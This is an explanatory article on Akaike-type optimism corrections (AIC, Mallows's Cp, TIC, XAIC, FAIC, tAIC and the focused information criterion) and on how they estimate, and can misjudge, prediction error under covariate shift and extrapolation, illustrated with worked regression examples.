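# Akaike-style optimism corrections when a model is tested outside its training inputs

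## In-sample error, optimism and the Akaike criterion

The Akaike information criterion (AIC) is a score for comparing statistical models fitted to the same data. Hirotugu Akaike proposed it in the early 1970s, and according to Cavanaugh and Neath (2019) it was the first model selection criterion to gain wide attention among statisticians. Fitting adjusts a model to match its data, so the model's error on those data tends to be lower than its error on new data. This gap usually grows with the number of adjustable parameters. AIC and related criteria estimate the gap and add it to the error on the fitted data.

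The size of the gap depends on where the new data lie. The standard theory assumes new outcomes at the same inputs as before, or at similar ones, but people often want predictions at quite different inputs. For example, an engineer may test a material at moderate temperatures and need to know how it behaves at high ones. The corrected error may then be too high or too low, and the model with the lowest corrected error may also not be the best one to use.

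### Four errors in one small regression

*Resampling Plans and the Estimation of Prediction Error* (2021), a survey of ways to judge predictions, includes a simulated example with 20 pairs of an input x and an outcome y. The true relation is a gently rising line plus a cosine wave, and each outcome is the true value plus random noise of variance 2. The model is a fourth-degree polynomial. Least squares chooses its five coefficients to minimize the sum of squared differences between the outcomes and the fitted values.

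The average squared gap over the 20 points is the training error, here 1.99. Now keep the 20 training inputs, draw a new outcome at each of them, and average the squared error over all such redraws. This is the in-sample error. The simulation supplies the true curve, so the in-sample error of the fitted polynomial has an exact value, 2.40, which is 21% above the training error. (Usage varies, and some textbooks use "in-sample error" for the training error itself.)

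A third quantity is the error on new inputs and outcomes drawn from the population that produced the training pairs. Some of the new inputs fall between the training inputs or a little beyond them, where the data constrain the fitted curve less. Rosset and Tibshirani (2017), in *From Fixed-X to Random-X Regression*, proved that for least squares this error is on average at least as large as the in-sample error, whatever the true relation between input and outcome, as long as the noise does not depend on the input. But ridge regression, which shrinks coefficients towards zero, can have a smaller error on new inputs than in-sample when the shrinkage is heavy.

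Target error is the expected error on new outcomes at the target inputs, the inputs where someone will use or judge the model. If the target inputs follow the training distribution, the third and fourth errors are equal. But the target inputs may also lie outside the range of the 20 training inputs, for example at x = 11. As x moves away from the data, the polynomial's x⁴ term dominates while the true curve remains a line plus a wave, so the target error eventually grows without limit.

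### Efron's optimism identity

Optimism is the amount by which training error falls short, on average, of the error one wants to estimate. For in-sample error, the Stanford statistician Bradley Efron gave a general formula, which Efron (1986), in *How Biased Is the Apparent Error Rate of a Prediction Rule?*, proved for a wide family of error measures. With squared error the proof takes a few lines. Let yᵢ be the outcome at training input i, μᵢ its true mean, σ² the noise variance and ŷᵢ the fitted value. Let yᵢ′ be a new outcome at the same input. Expanding both squares around μᵢ and averaging over the noise gives

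E(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² = σ² + E(ŷᵢ − μᵢ)² − 2 Cov(yᵢ, ŷᵢ)

E(yᵢ′ − ŷᵢ)² = σ² + E(ŷᵢ − μᵢ)²

The second line has no covariance term because the new outcome played no part in the fit. Subtracting the first line from the second and averaging over the n training points leaves

optimism = (2/n) Σᵢ Cov(yᵢ, ŷᵢ)

Each covariance measures how strongly an outcome influences its own fitted value. The argument does not assume that the model is correct or has a particular form.

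In least squares with p coefficients (counting the intercept), the fitted values are ŷ = Hy, where H = X(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ and X is the table of inputs. So Cov(yᵢ, ŷᵢ) = σ²Hᵢᵢ. Here Hᵢᵢ is the leverage of input i, which is the variance of the fitted value there divided by the noise variance. The leverages add up to p, so the optimism is exactly 2σ²p/n.

For the polynomial this comes to 2 × 2 × 5/20 = 1.0, but the gap in this data set was only 0.41. The identity gives an average over many data sets. On average, a five-coefficient model close to the truth would have a training error of about 1.5 and an in-sample error of about 2.5. In this data set, the training error was well above 1.5 and the in-sample error was just below 2.5.

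Efron's example was a professional football kicker's record of 100 field-goal attempts from 12 to 55 yards. A two-parameter logistic curve, predicting success or failure from distance, got 31 of the 100 kicks wrong, and Efron estimated the optimism of that 31% error rate at only 1.2 percentage points. Refitted to a random 20 of the kicks, the curve got 8 wrong, and the estimated optimism rose to 6.6 points.

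### Mallows's Cp and the Akaike criterion

Adding an estimate of the optimism to the training error gives Mallows's Cp:

Cp = training error + 2σ̂²p/n

The second term is the penalty, which a criterion adds to make up for optimism. The estimate σ̂² usually comes from the largest model under comparison. For the polynomial, σ̂² is 2.65 and Cp is about 3.3, well above the true 2.40, which suggests how noisy such corrections are with 20 points. Mallows (1973), in *Some Comments on Cp*, treated the inputs as fixed by design and aimed at good predictions "in the general vicinity of the data at hand". The article also sketches a version for a different region of interest, an early form of a penalty at new inputs.

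AIC extends the idea to any model that assigns probabilities to outcomes. If L is the likelihood, the probability (or density) that the fitted model gives to the observed data, and k is the number of fitted parameters, then

AIC = −2 log L + 2k

and lower is better. Hansen (2010), in *A Winner's Curse for Econometric Models*, gives a clear account of the 2k. Suppose the model family contains the truth and the sample is large. On the training data, twice the log-likelihood at the fitted parameters exceeds its value at the true parameters by k on average. On an independent sample of the same size it falls short by k on average. The two together make 2k. AIC therefore estimates −2 times the log-likelihood that the fitted model would give to a second sample of the same size from the same source. For a linear model with normal noise of known variance, AIC equals Cp multiplied by n/σ², plus a constant,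 so the two always rank models alike.

The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) replaces AIC's penalty of 2 per parameter with log n. *Lecture 21*, a set of Carnegie Mellon course notes on model selection, reports that BIC tends to find the true model as data accumulate, if that model is among the candidates, but that AIC's choice tends to predict better.

### Takeuchi's version for misspecified models

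A misspecified model is one whose family does not contain the true relation between input and outcome. The step in Akaike's derivation that yields exactly k parameters fails for such models, and *Lecture 21* calls that step "rather more dubious" than the rest, since hardly any model in use contains the truth. Kei Takeuchi's 1976 criterion leaves it out:

TIC = −2 log L + 2 tr(A⁻¹B)

Here A is the average curvature of the negative log-likelihood at the fitted parameters, B is the average outer product of the individual observations' gradients, and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. If the model is correct, A and B agree in large samples and the trace is k. If the user of a linear regression fixes the noise variance at half its true value, B is twice A, the trace is 2k, and the penalty per coefficient doubles.

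The trace is harder to compute than a parameter count. *Prediction Errors for Penalized Regressions based on Generalized Approximate Message Passing* (2022) notes that the time needed to invert the matrix grows as the cube of its dimension, and that the result fluctuates widely when A has eigenvalues near zero, so plain AIC is sometimes better. Neural networks have many such eigenvalues. *On the interplay between noise and curvature and its effect on optimization* (2019) dropped the small ones, and *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* (2026) kept only the diagonals of A and B. TIC relaxes the assumption about the model but keeps the one about inputs, because A and B are averages over the training data.

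### Cross-validation

Cross-validation estimates error by holding data out. K-fold cross-validation splits the data at random into K parts, commonly 5 or 10, fits the model on all but one part, measures its error on the part left out, and averages the error over the K parts. Leave-one-out cross-validation sets K equal to n. For least squares it needs no refitting, because the estimate equals the average of [(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)/(1 − Hᵢᵢ)]².

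That shortcut leads approximately to Cp if every leverage is replaced by the average leverage, p/n. When p/n is small, 1/(1 − p/n)² is close to 1 + 2p/n, so the leave-one-out error is close to the training error plus 2p/n times the training error. This is Cp with the training error in place of the noise variance. Stone (1977), in *An Asymptotic Equivalence of Choice of Model by Cross-Validation and Akaike's Criterion*, showed more generally that leave-one-out cross-validation and TIC make equivalent choices in large samples for models fitted by maximum likelihood. *On Statistical Efficiency in Learning* (2020) describes AIC as the special case of TIC for correct models.

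Cross-validation needs neither a noise variance nor a correct model, but its estimates have higher variance. It estimates error on fresh inputs from the training distribution, for a model fitted to slightly fewer points. In the polynomial example it gave 3.59, and 40% of that came from the single point at x = 6. Efron (1986) fitted straight lines to 20 simulated data sets of 20 points each. As an estimate of in-sample error, Cp had a mean squared error of 0.35 and cross-validation 1.60. As estimates of error on fresh inputs, the figures were 1.71 and 1.47, so cross-validation was only slightly better even for the quantity it is meant to estimate.

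An optimism-corrected estimate also describes an average fit more than the fit in hand. *Resampling Plans and the Estimation of Prediction Error* simulated 100 sets of outcomes for 200 transplant patients. Cross-validation averaged 1.16, close to the true error of 1.07, but its correlation with the true error across the 100 sets was −0.58. Covariance penalties, the family that includes Cp and AIC, had the same fault. The paper also objects to calling cross-validation an "outsample" estimate, which it considers "dangerous terminology" if anyone takes it to cover particular points beyond the training inputs. The error at x = 11 probably exceeds 3.59.

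### What the corrections assume

The 2k penalty in the Akaike criterion assumes that a model is tested on the same inputs it was trained on. Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs differs between training and use, but outcomes depend on inputs in the same way. Cavanaugh and Neath write that a good model should predict new data "arising from the same phenomenon". Data under covariate shift fit that description but violate the same-inputs assumption.

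The damage depends on whether there are any training data at the target inputs. In weak extrapolation, training inputs are rare there but present. Overlap, the condition that training inputs occur wherever target inputs do, still holds, so an analyst can use importance weights to give the few relevant points more influence. In strong extrapolation, there are no training inputs there at all, and the prediction rests on the form of the model. Efron's kicking curve gives a probability for a 65-yard attempt, but the data include no kick from that distance to check it against.

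Efron's identity holds even when the model is wrong, provided the test inputs are the same as the training inputs. A wrong model is harder to handle at new inputs, because the best straight line through a curved relation depends on where the inputs lie. A line that fits well over the training range can be far from the best line for the target inputs.

AIC requires few parameters relative to data because it replaces the sum of covariances with a parameter count, which is a large-sample approximation. In the transplant simulation, with 17 coefficients and 200 patients, the estimated sum averaged 23. The extreme case is a model that passes through every training point, as large neural networks can. Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024), in *Revisiting Optimism and Model Complexity in the Wake of Overparameterized Machine Learning*, point out that the optimism and the in-sample error are then both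 2σ² for every such model. In-sample error therefore cannot rank these models, even though the error of a good one on fresh inputs can approach σ², the lowest possible value.

### Size, ranking and the lowest estimate

A biased estimate of error can still rank models correctly. *Estimating Error*, a chapter of online lecture notes, defends cross-validation on the ground that its bias is roughly the same for every candidate. When the bias differs between candidates, the ranking can be wrong. For example, with 20 points and a noise variance of 2, Cp adds a penalty of 0.2 for each extra coefficient, so it keeps a term that lowers the training error by 0.3. If the correct penalty at the target inputs were 0.4, the term should be dropped, and Cp would have chosen the wrong model.

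Choosing the model with the lowest estimated error introduces another bias, even when inputs do not shift. If ten equally good models have independent, unbiased, normally distributed error estimates, the lowest estimate will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations below the true error. Hansen shows that, for likelihood-based criteria, the selected model may also predict worse. If a model's fit to the training data exceeds that of its own best parameters by some amount, its expected fit to new data, given the training data, falls short of theirs by the same amount. AIC subtracts the average excess, k, so a search over many similar models tends to pick one whose excess was unusually large.

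*Estimating Error* gives an example with 100 observations of pure noise and 500 useless predictors. Stepwise selection by AIC, stopped at 25 predictors, produced a model whose leave-one-out error was 0.18, although no model could have a true error below 1. Mallows warned in 1973 against simply choosing the subset with the lowest Cp. With uncorrelated inputs and a large sample, that rule's expected squared estimation error can reach 165% of the full model's, and the rule does badly when many subsets score almost equally. Repeating the whole selection inside each cross-validation fold removes the bias in the reported error, because the held-out points then have no part in the choice, but those points still come from the training distribution.

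## The penalty at new inputs when the model is correct

Suppose a model family contains the true relation between input and outcome, and only the inputs change between training and use. The fitted model is then right on average at every input. Its error at a target input comes from noise in the new outcome and noise in the training outcomes, which makes the coefficients uncertain. For least squares, this error has an exact formula that uses the target inputs but no outcomes there. Several relatives of AIC build on this formula. If the model is correct, they estimate the size of the target error correctly, but they do not necessarily rank models better than AIC.

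### Target error for least squares

Write x for the list of regressors at an input, including a 1 for the intercept. Each outcome is xᵀβ plus independent noise of variance σ², and X is the table of the n training inputs. The least-squares estimate β̂ = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy has covariance matrix σ²(XᵀX)⁻¹, so the prediction xᵀβ̂ has the true value xᵀβ as its mean and σ²xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x as its variance. Dividing the variance by σ² gives the leverage of x, which exists for any input, including those that the training data lack. The new outcome brings its own noise, independent of the fit, so

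target error at x = σ² + σ² xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x

With many target inputs, the leverage term becomes an average. Let Σ̂ = XᵀX/n be the second-moment matrix of the training inputs, which is the average of xxᵀ over them, and let Σ be the same matrix for the target inputs. Then

target error = σ² + (σ²/n) tr(Σ̂⁻¹Σ)

*Estimation of prediction error with known covariate shift* (Xu and Tibshirani, 2022) gives the prediction error at the new inputs as σ² + (σ²/n)tr(Σ̂⁻¹Σ), where Σ̂ and Σ are the second-moment matrices of the training and test inputs. If the two matrices are equal, the trace is p, the number of coefficients, and the formula gives the in-sample error, σ² + σ²p/n. Otherwise the shift changes the error by (σ²/n)(tr(Σ̂⁻¹Σ) − p). In a regression without an intercept, if the test inputs are the training inputs doubled, the trace rises from p to 4p.

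The formula does not depend on whether any training input lies near the target. If XᵀX is invertible, it stays finite even far from the training inputs, because the coefficients of a correct model apply at every input.

Suppose a straight line is fitted to data at 11 training inputs evenly spaced from 0 to 1, with known noise variance σ², and used to predict at x = 2. The leverage at x is 1/n + (x − x̄)²/Σ(xᵢ − x̄)², where n is the number of training inputs xᵢ and x̄ is their mean. Here that is 1/11 + 1.5²/1.1 = 2.14.

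Adding a squared term to the line raises the leverage at x by z(x)²/S, where z(x) is x² minus its least-squares line fitted to the training inputs, and S is the sum of z² over those inputs. In this example, z(x) = (x − 0.5)² − 0.1 and S is 0.0858. At x = 2, z is 2.15 and the leverage increases by 53.9.

| Model | Leverage at x = 2 | In-sample error | Target error at x = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 2.14 | 1.18σ² | 3.14σ² |
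| Quadratic | 56.0 | 1.27σ² | 57.0σ² |

Mallows's Cp estimates the in-sample column, so for the quadratic it underestimates the error at x = 2 by a factor of about 45, even though the model is correct.

### XAIC and FAIC

Of the two corrections of k that make up AIC's penalty, only the one for the second sample depends on where the new data lie. Van Ommen (2014), in *Combining predictions from linear models when training and test inputs differ*, replaced it with a quantity κ that depends on the target inputs:

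XAIC = −2 log L + k + κ

XAIC stands for extra-sample AIC. Its aim is −2 times the expected log-likelihood of n′ new outcomes at target inputs X′, multiplied by n/n′ to match the size of the training set. The derivation starts from a second-order expansion of that log-likelihood around the true parameters. The first-order term averages to zero at every input, because the model family contains the truth. The second-order term is the estimation error in the parameters, weighted by the curvature of the log-likelihood at the target inputs, and its average is

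κ = (n/n′) tr[I(θ₀ | X′) Cov(θ̂)]

where I(θ₀ | X′) is the Fisher information, the expected curvature at the true parameters θ₀, and Cov(θ̂) is the covariance matrix of the estimates.

The remaining term is the log-likelihood of the target outcomes at the true parameters, which cannot be computed. Van Ommen assumes that its average per observation is the same at the training and target inputs, which holds when the noise has the same distribution at every input. The training outcomes can then replace the target outcomes in this term. Adding AIC's usual k for the fit to the training data gives the penalty k + κ.

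In a linear model with normal noise the information matrix is X′ᵀX′/σ² and the covariance is σ²(XᵀX)⁻¹. The noise variance cancels:

κ = (n/n′) tr[X′ᵀX′(XᵀX)⁻¹]

κ is n times the average leverage of the target inputs. If the target inputs are the training inputs, κ equals k and XAIC is AIC. With a known variance, the result is exact at any sample size, and XAIC is RSS/σ² + k + κ, up to a constant. RSS is the residual sum of squares, the sum of squared gaps between outcomes and fitted values. For a correct line in the example, RSS/σ² averages 9, k is 2 and κ is 23.5. The total of 34.5 matches 11 times the target error of 3.14.

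Someone who knows the target inputs can put them straight into X′. Someone who knows only their distribution can use the expected value of κ. Van Ommen also proposed a version for a single input, called focused AIC or FAIC, in which X′ is the one point x that needs a prediction:

FAIC = −2 log L + k + n xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x

For the line, the last term is 1 at the centre of the training inputs and 23.5 at x = 2. FAIC can therefore choose a complex model where data are plentiful and a simple one far from the data. The resulting curve may jump where the chosen model changes. Averaging the candidates with weights that depend on their scores removes the jumps.

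In a linear model κ does not depend on the outcomes, so for fixed inputs XAIC varies no more than AIC from one data set to another. With a known noise variance and a flat prior on the coefficients, the target error above, σ²(1 + κ/n), is also the variance of the Bayesian predictive distribution for a new outcome at x.

With x = 2 as the only target input, XAIC and FAIC coincide. AIC selects the quadratic if it lowers the residual sum of squares by more than 2σ². XAIC selects it only if the drop exceeds (1 + 616.1 − 23.5)σ², or about 594σ², where 616.1 and 23.5 are the two models' values of κ.

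If the model must also estimate the noise variance, that variance counts as a parameter in k, κ rises by 1, and the exact penalty for a linear model becomes

k + κ + (k + κ)(k + 1)/(n − k − 1)

Setting κ = k gives AICc, the usual small-sample version of AIC. In the example, AICc selects the quadratic if it reduces the residual sum of squares by a factor of at least 1.6. The corrected XAIC would require a factor of about 10⁴³, so it could not select the quadratic on any realistic data set.

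### Fresh inputs from the training distribution

The change in penalty is far smaller when the target inputs are new draws from the distribution that produced the training inputs. Least-squares error still rises, because the average of an inverse matrix is at least as large as the inverse of the average. For normally distributed inputs, the expected value of (XᵀX)⁻¹ is Σ⁻¹/(n − p − 1), so the leverage at a fresh input averages p/(n − p − 1), compared with p/n at the training inputs. Rosset and Tibshirani add the difference to Mallows's Cp and call the result RCp:

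RCp = training error + (σ²p/n)[2 + (p + 1)/(n − p − 1)]

With 100 observations and 10 coefficients, the bracket is 2.12. With 50 coefficients it is 3.04, which makes the penalty about 1.5 times the Cp penalty. With 11 observations, adding a third coefficient improves the criterion only if it lowers the residual sum of squares by more than 2.96σ², compared with 2σ² under Cp.

The formula does not depend on how the normal inputs are correlated. It also holds in the limit for many non-normal inputs, if p/n tends to a constant below 1. It can fail when inputs are both long-tailed and dependent. In simulations with such inputs drawn from a t distribution with four degrees of freedom, the excess variance was well above the formula's value.

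If σ² is unknown, substituting its usual estimate into RCp gives RSS(n − 1)/[(n − p)(n − p − 1)], a criterion that John Tukey proposed in 1967. With half as many coefficients as observations, this criterion has roughly 16 times the variance of RCp with a known σ². RCp also assumes that the model is correct. For incorrect models, Rosset and Tibshirani add an estimate of the extra bias at new inputs, computed from the leave-one-out residuals, and call the sum RCp⁺.

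Van Ommen proved, without assuming normal inputs, that each coefficient added to a linear model raises the expected value of κ at a fresh input by at least 1, and by more than 1 in all but a trivial case. AIC adds exactly 1 per coefficient for this part of the penalty, so it understates the error of large models by more than that of small ones. The understatement vanishes as n grows with the model held fixed. Under covariate shift, it need not vanish relative to the penalty, because κ tends to tr(Σ_train⁻¹Σ), where Σ_train is the second-moment matrix of the training distribution. This trace can be any multiple of k.

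### Correlated outcomes

The formulas so far assume independent outcomes. Measurements of the same child at several ages are dependent, as are soil samples from neighbouring spots. The training outcomes then contain information about the target outcomes beyond what the mean curve provides. Rabinowicz and Rosset (2020) derived the penalty for this case in *Assessing prediction error at interpolation and extrapolation points*.

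Let the training outcomes y have covariance matrix V and the n* target outcomes y* have covariance matrix V*. The predictions are Hy at the training inputs and H*y at the target inputs, where neither matrix depends on the outcomes and both sets of predictions are right on average. Expanding the squares gives

target error = (1/n*)[tr V* + tr(H*VH*ᵀ) − 2 tr(H* Cov(y, y*))]

expected training error = (1/n)[tr V + tr(HVHᵀ) − 2 tr(HV)]

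and the penalty is the difference. Each line adds the variance of the outcomes to the variance of the predictions and subtracts twice the covariance between them. In Efron's identity for new outcomes at the training inputs, only the training error has a covariance term. Here the target error has one as well, and it can be large. Suppose that the mean is known to be zero and that there is one training outcome y, with variance v and correlation ρ with a target outcome of the same variance. The best prediction is ρy. The three terms are v, ρ²v and −2ρ²v, so the target error is (1 − ρ²)v.

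For normal outcomes Rabinowicz and Rosset use the log-likelihood in place of squared error. Their estimator, tAI, is the average negative log-likelihood of the training data plus a penalty C. In generalised least squares, which weights the data by V⁻¹, and with target outcomes independent of the training outcomes,

C = p/n + ½ log(|V*|^(1/n*) / |V|^(1/n)) + ½ tr{(XᵀV⁻¹X)⁻¹[X*ᵀV*⁻¹X*/n* − XᵀV⁻¹X/n]}

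The logarithm compares the noise levels of the target and training outcomes. The trace compares how much information an average target input and an average training input would give about the coefficients. If all outcomes are independent with variance σ², the logarithm is zero and C reduces to (k + κ)/2n, which is XAIC's penalty divided by 2n.

If the target outcomes do correlate with the training outcomes, the general formula is

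C = ½ log(|R*|^(1/n*) / |R|^(1/n)) + ½ (D* − D)

Here R* is the covariance matrix of the target outcomes given the training data, and R is the same matrix for new outcomes at the training inputs. D* and D are the two expansions above with R*⁻¹ and R⁻¹ inserted at the front of every trace. The criterion tAIC selects the model with the lowest tAI.

The covariance matrices are rarely known. Estimating them adds variance to tAI and can bias it. The formula also fails if the predictions are biased, because extra terms then appear that contain the true means at the training and target inputs, which the model is supposed to estimate.

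### A parametric bootstrap

Many fitting methods have no formula for target error. Xu and Tibshirani simulate it instead, for a user who has the target inputs but no outcomes there:

1. Fit the model to the training data.
2. Use the fitted model, including its noise, to generate artificial outcomes at the training inputs and at the target inputs.
3. Refit the model to the artificial training outcomes.
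4. Predict the artificial target outcomes with the refitted model and record the average loss.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times and average the results.

The loss can be squared error, the share of wrong classifications or another measure that suits the problem. A second version starts from a separate estimate of in-sample error, such as Cp, and uses the simulation only to estimate the difference between error at the target inputs and in-sample error.

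For least squares, both versions are unbiased when the model is correct, but they are unnecessary because with enough repetitions step 5 returns σ̂²(1 + average leverage), which can be computed directly. The method is useful for logistic regression and for the lasso, a regression that shrinks coefficients and sets some to zero.

The lasso needs a further correction. Its coefficients are too small on average, so the artificial data contain too weak a signal, and the refitted coefficients shrink again. One remedy multiplies the final estimate by the squared length of the original coefficient vector divided by the average squared length of the refitted vectors. Another generates the artificial data from the relaxed lasso, which shrinks the coefficients less.

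The method needs no overlap between training and target inputs, which Xu and Tibshirani count as an advantage over importance weighting. But at x = 2 the artificial outcomes come from the fitted curve. If the fitted model is a line, every artificial data set is generated from a straight line, so the simulation cannot reveal a bend in the true relationship. Xu and Tibshirani accept that performance is "heavily dependent on obtaining a good parametric model". The method can also take a lot of computing time, since each repetition needs a refit.

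### Does a larger penalty improve the ranking?

XAIC assumes that every candidate model contains the truth. If both the line and the quadratic contain it, the truth is a line, and the line predicts better at every input where z is not zero. There is a choice to make only if the truth may be curved, and if it is curved, the assumption fails for the line.

Suppose that the quadratic contains the truth and that the true coefficient of the squared term is γ. The line's prediction at x is then off by γz(x) on average. The quadratic has no such bias, but it has extra variance σ²z(x)²/S. The expected squared error of the line minus that of the quadratic is therefore

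z(x)²γ² − z(x)²σ²/S = z(x)²(γ² − σ²/S)

The input x affects only the factor z(x)², which is never negative. If the quadratic is better at one input, it is better at all inputs where z is not zero, and on average over any set of target inputs. So the model that is better at x = 2 is also better on average over the training inputs.

The quadratic is better when γ²S exceeds σ². Adding the quadratic term reduces the residual sum of squares by γ²S + σ² on average, so the two models break even when the average drop is 2σ², which is AIC's threshold. Cp and AIC compare the models correctly even though the line is wrong, because Efron's identity holds at the training inputs whether or not the model is correct.

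At x = 2, the quadratic's extra variance and the line's squared bias are both 593 times their averages over the training inputs. XAIC raises the threshold to 594σ² because it scales up the variance but leaves the squared bias at its training level. Van Ommen acknowledges that XAIC and FAIC favor a good overall fit to the training data and use the target inputs only to estimate how uncertain the prediction is.

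The next table gives the expected squared distance between the prediction and the true curve at x = 2, in units of σ² and excluding the noise in the new outcome. The last two columns are averages over data sets, with the model for each data set chosen by AIC or XAIC.

| γ²S/σ² | Line | Quadratic | AIC's choice | XAIC's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.1 | 56 | 33 | 2.1 |
| 1 | 56 | 56 | 67 | 56 |
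| 4 | 218 | 56 | 91 | 218 |
| 100 | 5,390 | 56 | 56 | 5,390 |
| 900 | 48,490 | 56 | 56 | 56 |

The top row shows the reason to use XAIC. If the truth is a line, AIC picks the quadratic with probability 0.157. *Practical advice on variable selection and reporting using Akaike information criterion* explains that comparing two nested models by AIC amounts to a likelihood-ratio test. With one extra parameter, the critical value is 2, and a chi-squared variable with one degree of freedom exceeds 2 with probability 0.157. These mistakes add about 31σ² to the expected squared error at x = 2, but only 0.05σ² on average over the training inputs. The quadratics that AIC picks by mistake have an average extra error of 196σ² at x = 2, compared with 54σ² for a quadratic fitted regardless of the data, because AIC picks the quadratic only when the noise has bent the curve noticeably.

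In the fourth row, where γ²S/σ² is 100, the estimated bend is about 10 standard errors from zero, and hardly any analyst would doubt it. XAIC still selects the line, which adds about 5,300σ² to the target error. The line's true target error is 5,391σ², but the average estimate is about 12σ² from XAIC and 38σ² from the parametric bootstrap with a variance estimated from the line's residuals.

XAIC does better than AIC here only if γ²S/σ² is below about 1.35. AIC's expected squared error at x = 2 never exceeds about 91σ² for any γ, while XAIC's reaches about 26,500σ² when the bend is just too small to pass XAIC's threshold.

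The large errors possible at x = 2 do not justify using XAIC to require stronger evidence of a bend, because missing a real bend also adds 593 times more squared error there than in training. For any rule that chooses between these two models from the size of the estimated bend, the expected squared error at x is the line's variance plus z(x)² times a quantity that does not depend on x. The best such rule for the training inputs is therefore also the best for x = 2. A stricter threshold makes sense if the analyst has prior reason to think the bend is small or absent, but that reason would apply equally to predictions within the training range.

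This weakens one argument for XAIC. Van Ommen's paper infers that AIC selects models that are too complex because it understates error more as models grow. The later version, a chapter of van Ommen (2015), *Better predictions when models are wrong or underspecified*, claims only that this "can sometimes" happen. When a single parameter is added, AIC understates the target error more for the larger model, yet its threshold is still correct.

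The size of the error also matters for decisions other than choosing a model. An engineer who sees a target error of 57σ² might run another test nearer x = 2, or not predict at all, but would have no such reason to after seeing Cp's 1.27σ². The gap between the two models' errors can be estimated by z(x)²(γ̂² − 2σ²/S), where γ̂ is the fitted coefficient. This estimate is unbiased at any x and has the same sign as AIC's comparison.

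### Two or more added parameters

The argument depends on there being only one added term. With q added terms, z(x) becomes a list of q numbers, γ a list of q coefficients and S a q × q matrix. The smaller model's squared error minus the larger one's is then

(z(x)ᵀγ)² − σ² z(x)ᵀS⁻¹z(x)

Which model has the lower expected error can now depend on the input x. The smaller model's bias depends on how z(x) lines up with γ, while the larger model's extra variance depends on how z(x) lines up with the directions that the training data determine poorly. Where z(x) is orthogonal to γ, the smaller model has no bias and therefore has the lower expected error. If γᵀSγ exceeds σ², the larger model has the lower expected error for some other directions of z(x).

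In the same example, suppose the true function is a quadratic with γ²S/σ² = 10, and we compare the line with a cubic. The cubic has the lower in-sample error, 1.36σ² against 2.09σ². AIC picks the cubic when it lowers the residual sum of squares by more than 4σ². The average drop is 12σ², and AIC picks the cubic about nine times in ten. That choice is wrong at x = 2, where the line's expected squared error is 541σ² and the cubic's is 1,620σ². Most of the cubic's error there comes from the cubic term, which the data between 0 and 1 barely determine.

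XAIC correctly keeps the line. But it selects the cubic only after a drop of about 17,800σ², although the cubic is already better than the line at x = 2 once γ²S/σ² exceeds 30. (The quadratic, if it is a candidate, is better than both.) The same difficulty arises when two candidates each add a different single term to the line, because the model containing both terms has two extra parameters. AIC penalizes the two candidates equally, even if one term takes ordinary values at the target inputs and the other takes values far beyond its training range.

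The focused information criterion (FIC), reviewed in *Focused Information Criteria* (Claeskens and Hjort, 2026), compares candidate models by how well they estimate a chosen quantity, such as the mean outcome at x. It estimates the squared bias and variance of that quantity under each candidate. The bias estimate comes from the coefficients of the widest model, with a deduction for their noise. With one added parameter, the factor that depends on x appears in both the bias and the variance and cancels, so FIC and AIC make the same choice in large samples. With several added parameters, their choices can differ. In data on 691 people with type 1 diabetes, Claeskens and Hjort compared 32 logistic regressions for the risk of serious eye disease. AIC chose one model for everybody, with pulse rate and urine protein as the optional predictors, while FIC chose different models for four patient profiles.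 Unlike XAIC, this version of FIC does not assume that every candidate is correct, but it does assume that the widest one is.

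## Estimating error when the model is wrong

XAIC, tAI and the parametric bootstrap estimate target error correctly if the model contains the true relation between input and outcome, but few models do. The average prediction of a misspecified model differs from the true mean, and this bias can be small at the training inputs and large at the target inputs. An analyst can estimate the bias by comparing the model with a larger one, if the larger model contains the true relation, or give more weight to training points that resemble the targets, if the training and target inputs overlap. Target error cannot be estimated without some assumption of this kind.

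### Bias that the residuals do not show

Let m be the true mean outcome at a target input x, and let a be the model's average prediction there over repeated training sets. For least squares,

target error at x = σ² + σ² × (leverage of x) + (m − a)²

The last term is the squared bias. If the truth is a quadratic with γ²S/σ² = 1, the earlier line, fitted at 11 inputs between 0 and 1, has a squared bias that averages 0.09σ² over the training inputs but is 53.9σ² at x = 2. The curvature raises the expected residual sum of squares from 9σ² to 10σ², an increase too small to notice in a single data set because that sum has a standard deviation of more than 4σ². Even a test of the quadratic coefficient, at the 5% level and with σ² known, would detect the curvature only 17% of the time.

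The same term appears in the general penalty that Rabinowicz and Rosset derived for squared error. The version in the previous section assumed that the predictions are right on average at both sets of inputs. Without that assumption, the penalty gains the quantity

(1/n*)‖μ* − H*μ‖² − (1/n)‖μ − Hμ‖²

where μ and μ* are the true means at the training and target inputs, H and H* are the matrices that turn outcomes into predictions, and ‖·‖² is a sum of squares. This is the average squared bias at the target inputs minus the average squared bias at the training inputs. The training residuals contain some information about the second part, because their mean is μ − Hμ. The first part depends on μ*, the mean of outcomes that nobody has observed.

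### The limit under strong extrapolation

Under strong extrapolation, no estimator of the target error can be unbiased without an assumption about the true function. Suppose the true curve changes only above x = 1, so that its value at x = 2 becomes m. The training outcomes keep the same distribution, because they depend on the curve only at the 11 training inputs. Any estimate computed from the training data and the target inputs therefore has the same average for every m. But the target error is σ² + v + (m − a)², where v and a are the variance and mean of the prediction at x = 2, so it can equal that average for at most two values of m. This applies to cross-validation, every penalty and every bootstrap, because the argument does not depend on the method of estimation.

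Upper limits on the error fail for the same reason. Suppose a procedure computes an upper limit U from the training data. The distribution of U does not depend on m, so for some value of m the true error exceeds U in 99% of data sets.

The ranking of two models is also at risk. Let their average predictions at x = 2 be a₁ and a₂, and their variances v₁ and v₂. The difference between their expected errors is

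v₁ − v₂ + (m − a₁)² − (m − a₂)²

If a₁ and a₂ differ, this changes linearly with m, so it is positive for some values of m and negative for others. For example, suppose the bend inside the training range is ten standard errors from zero, so that γ²S/σ² is 100. If the curve continues as the same quadratic, the expected squared distance from the truth at x = 2 is about 5,390σ² for the line and 56σ² for the quadratic. If the curve instead turns back above x = 1 and meets the line's average prediction at x = 2, the expected squared distance is 2.1σ² for the line and about 5,440σ² for the quadratic. The training data are the same in both cases. In the previous section, AIC ranked the line and the quadratic correctly at x = 2 only because the quadratic contained the truth there as well as between 0 and 1.

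The one exception is when the truth at the training inputs is exactly a line. Both models then have the same average prediction at x = 2, and the line has the lower expected error whatever m is, though the size of that error is still unknown.

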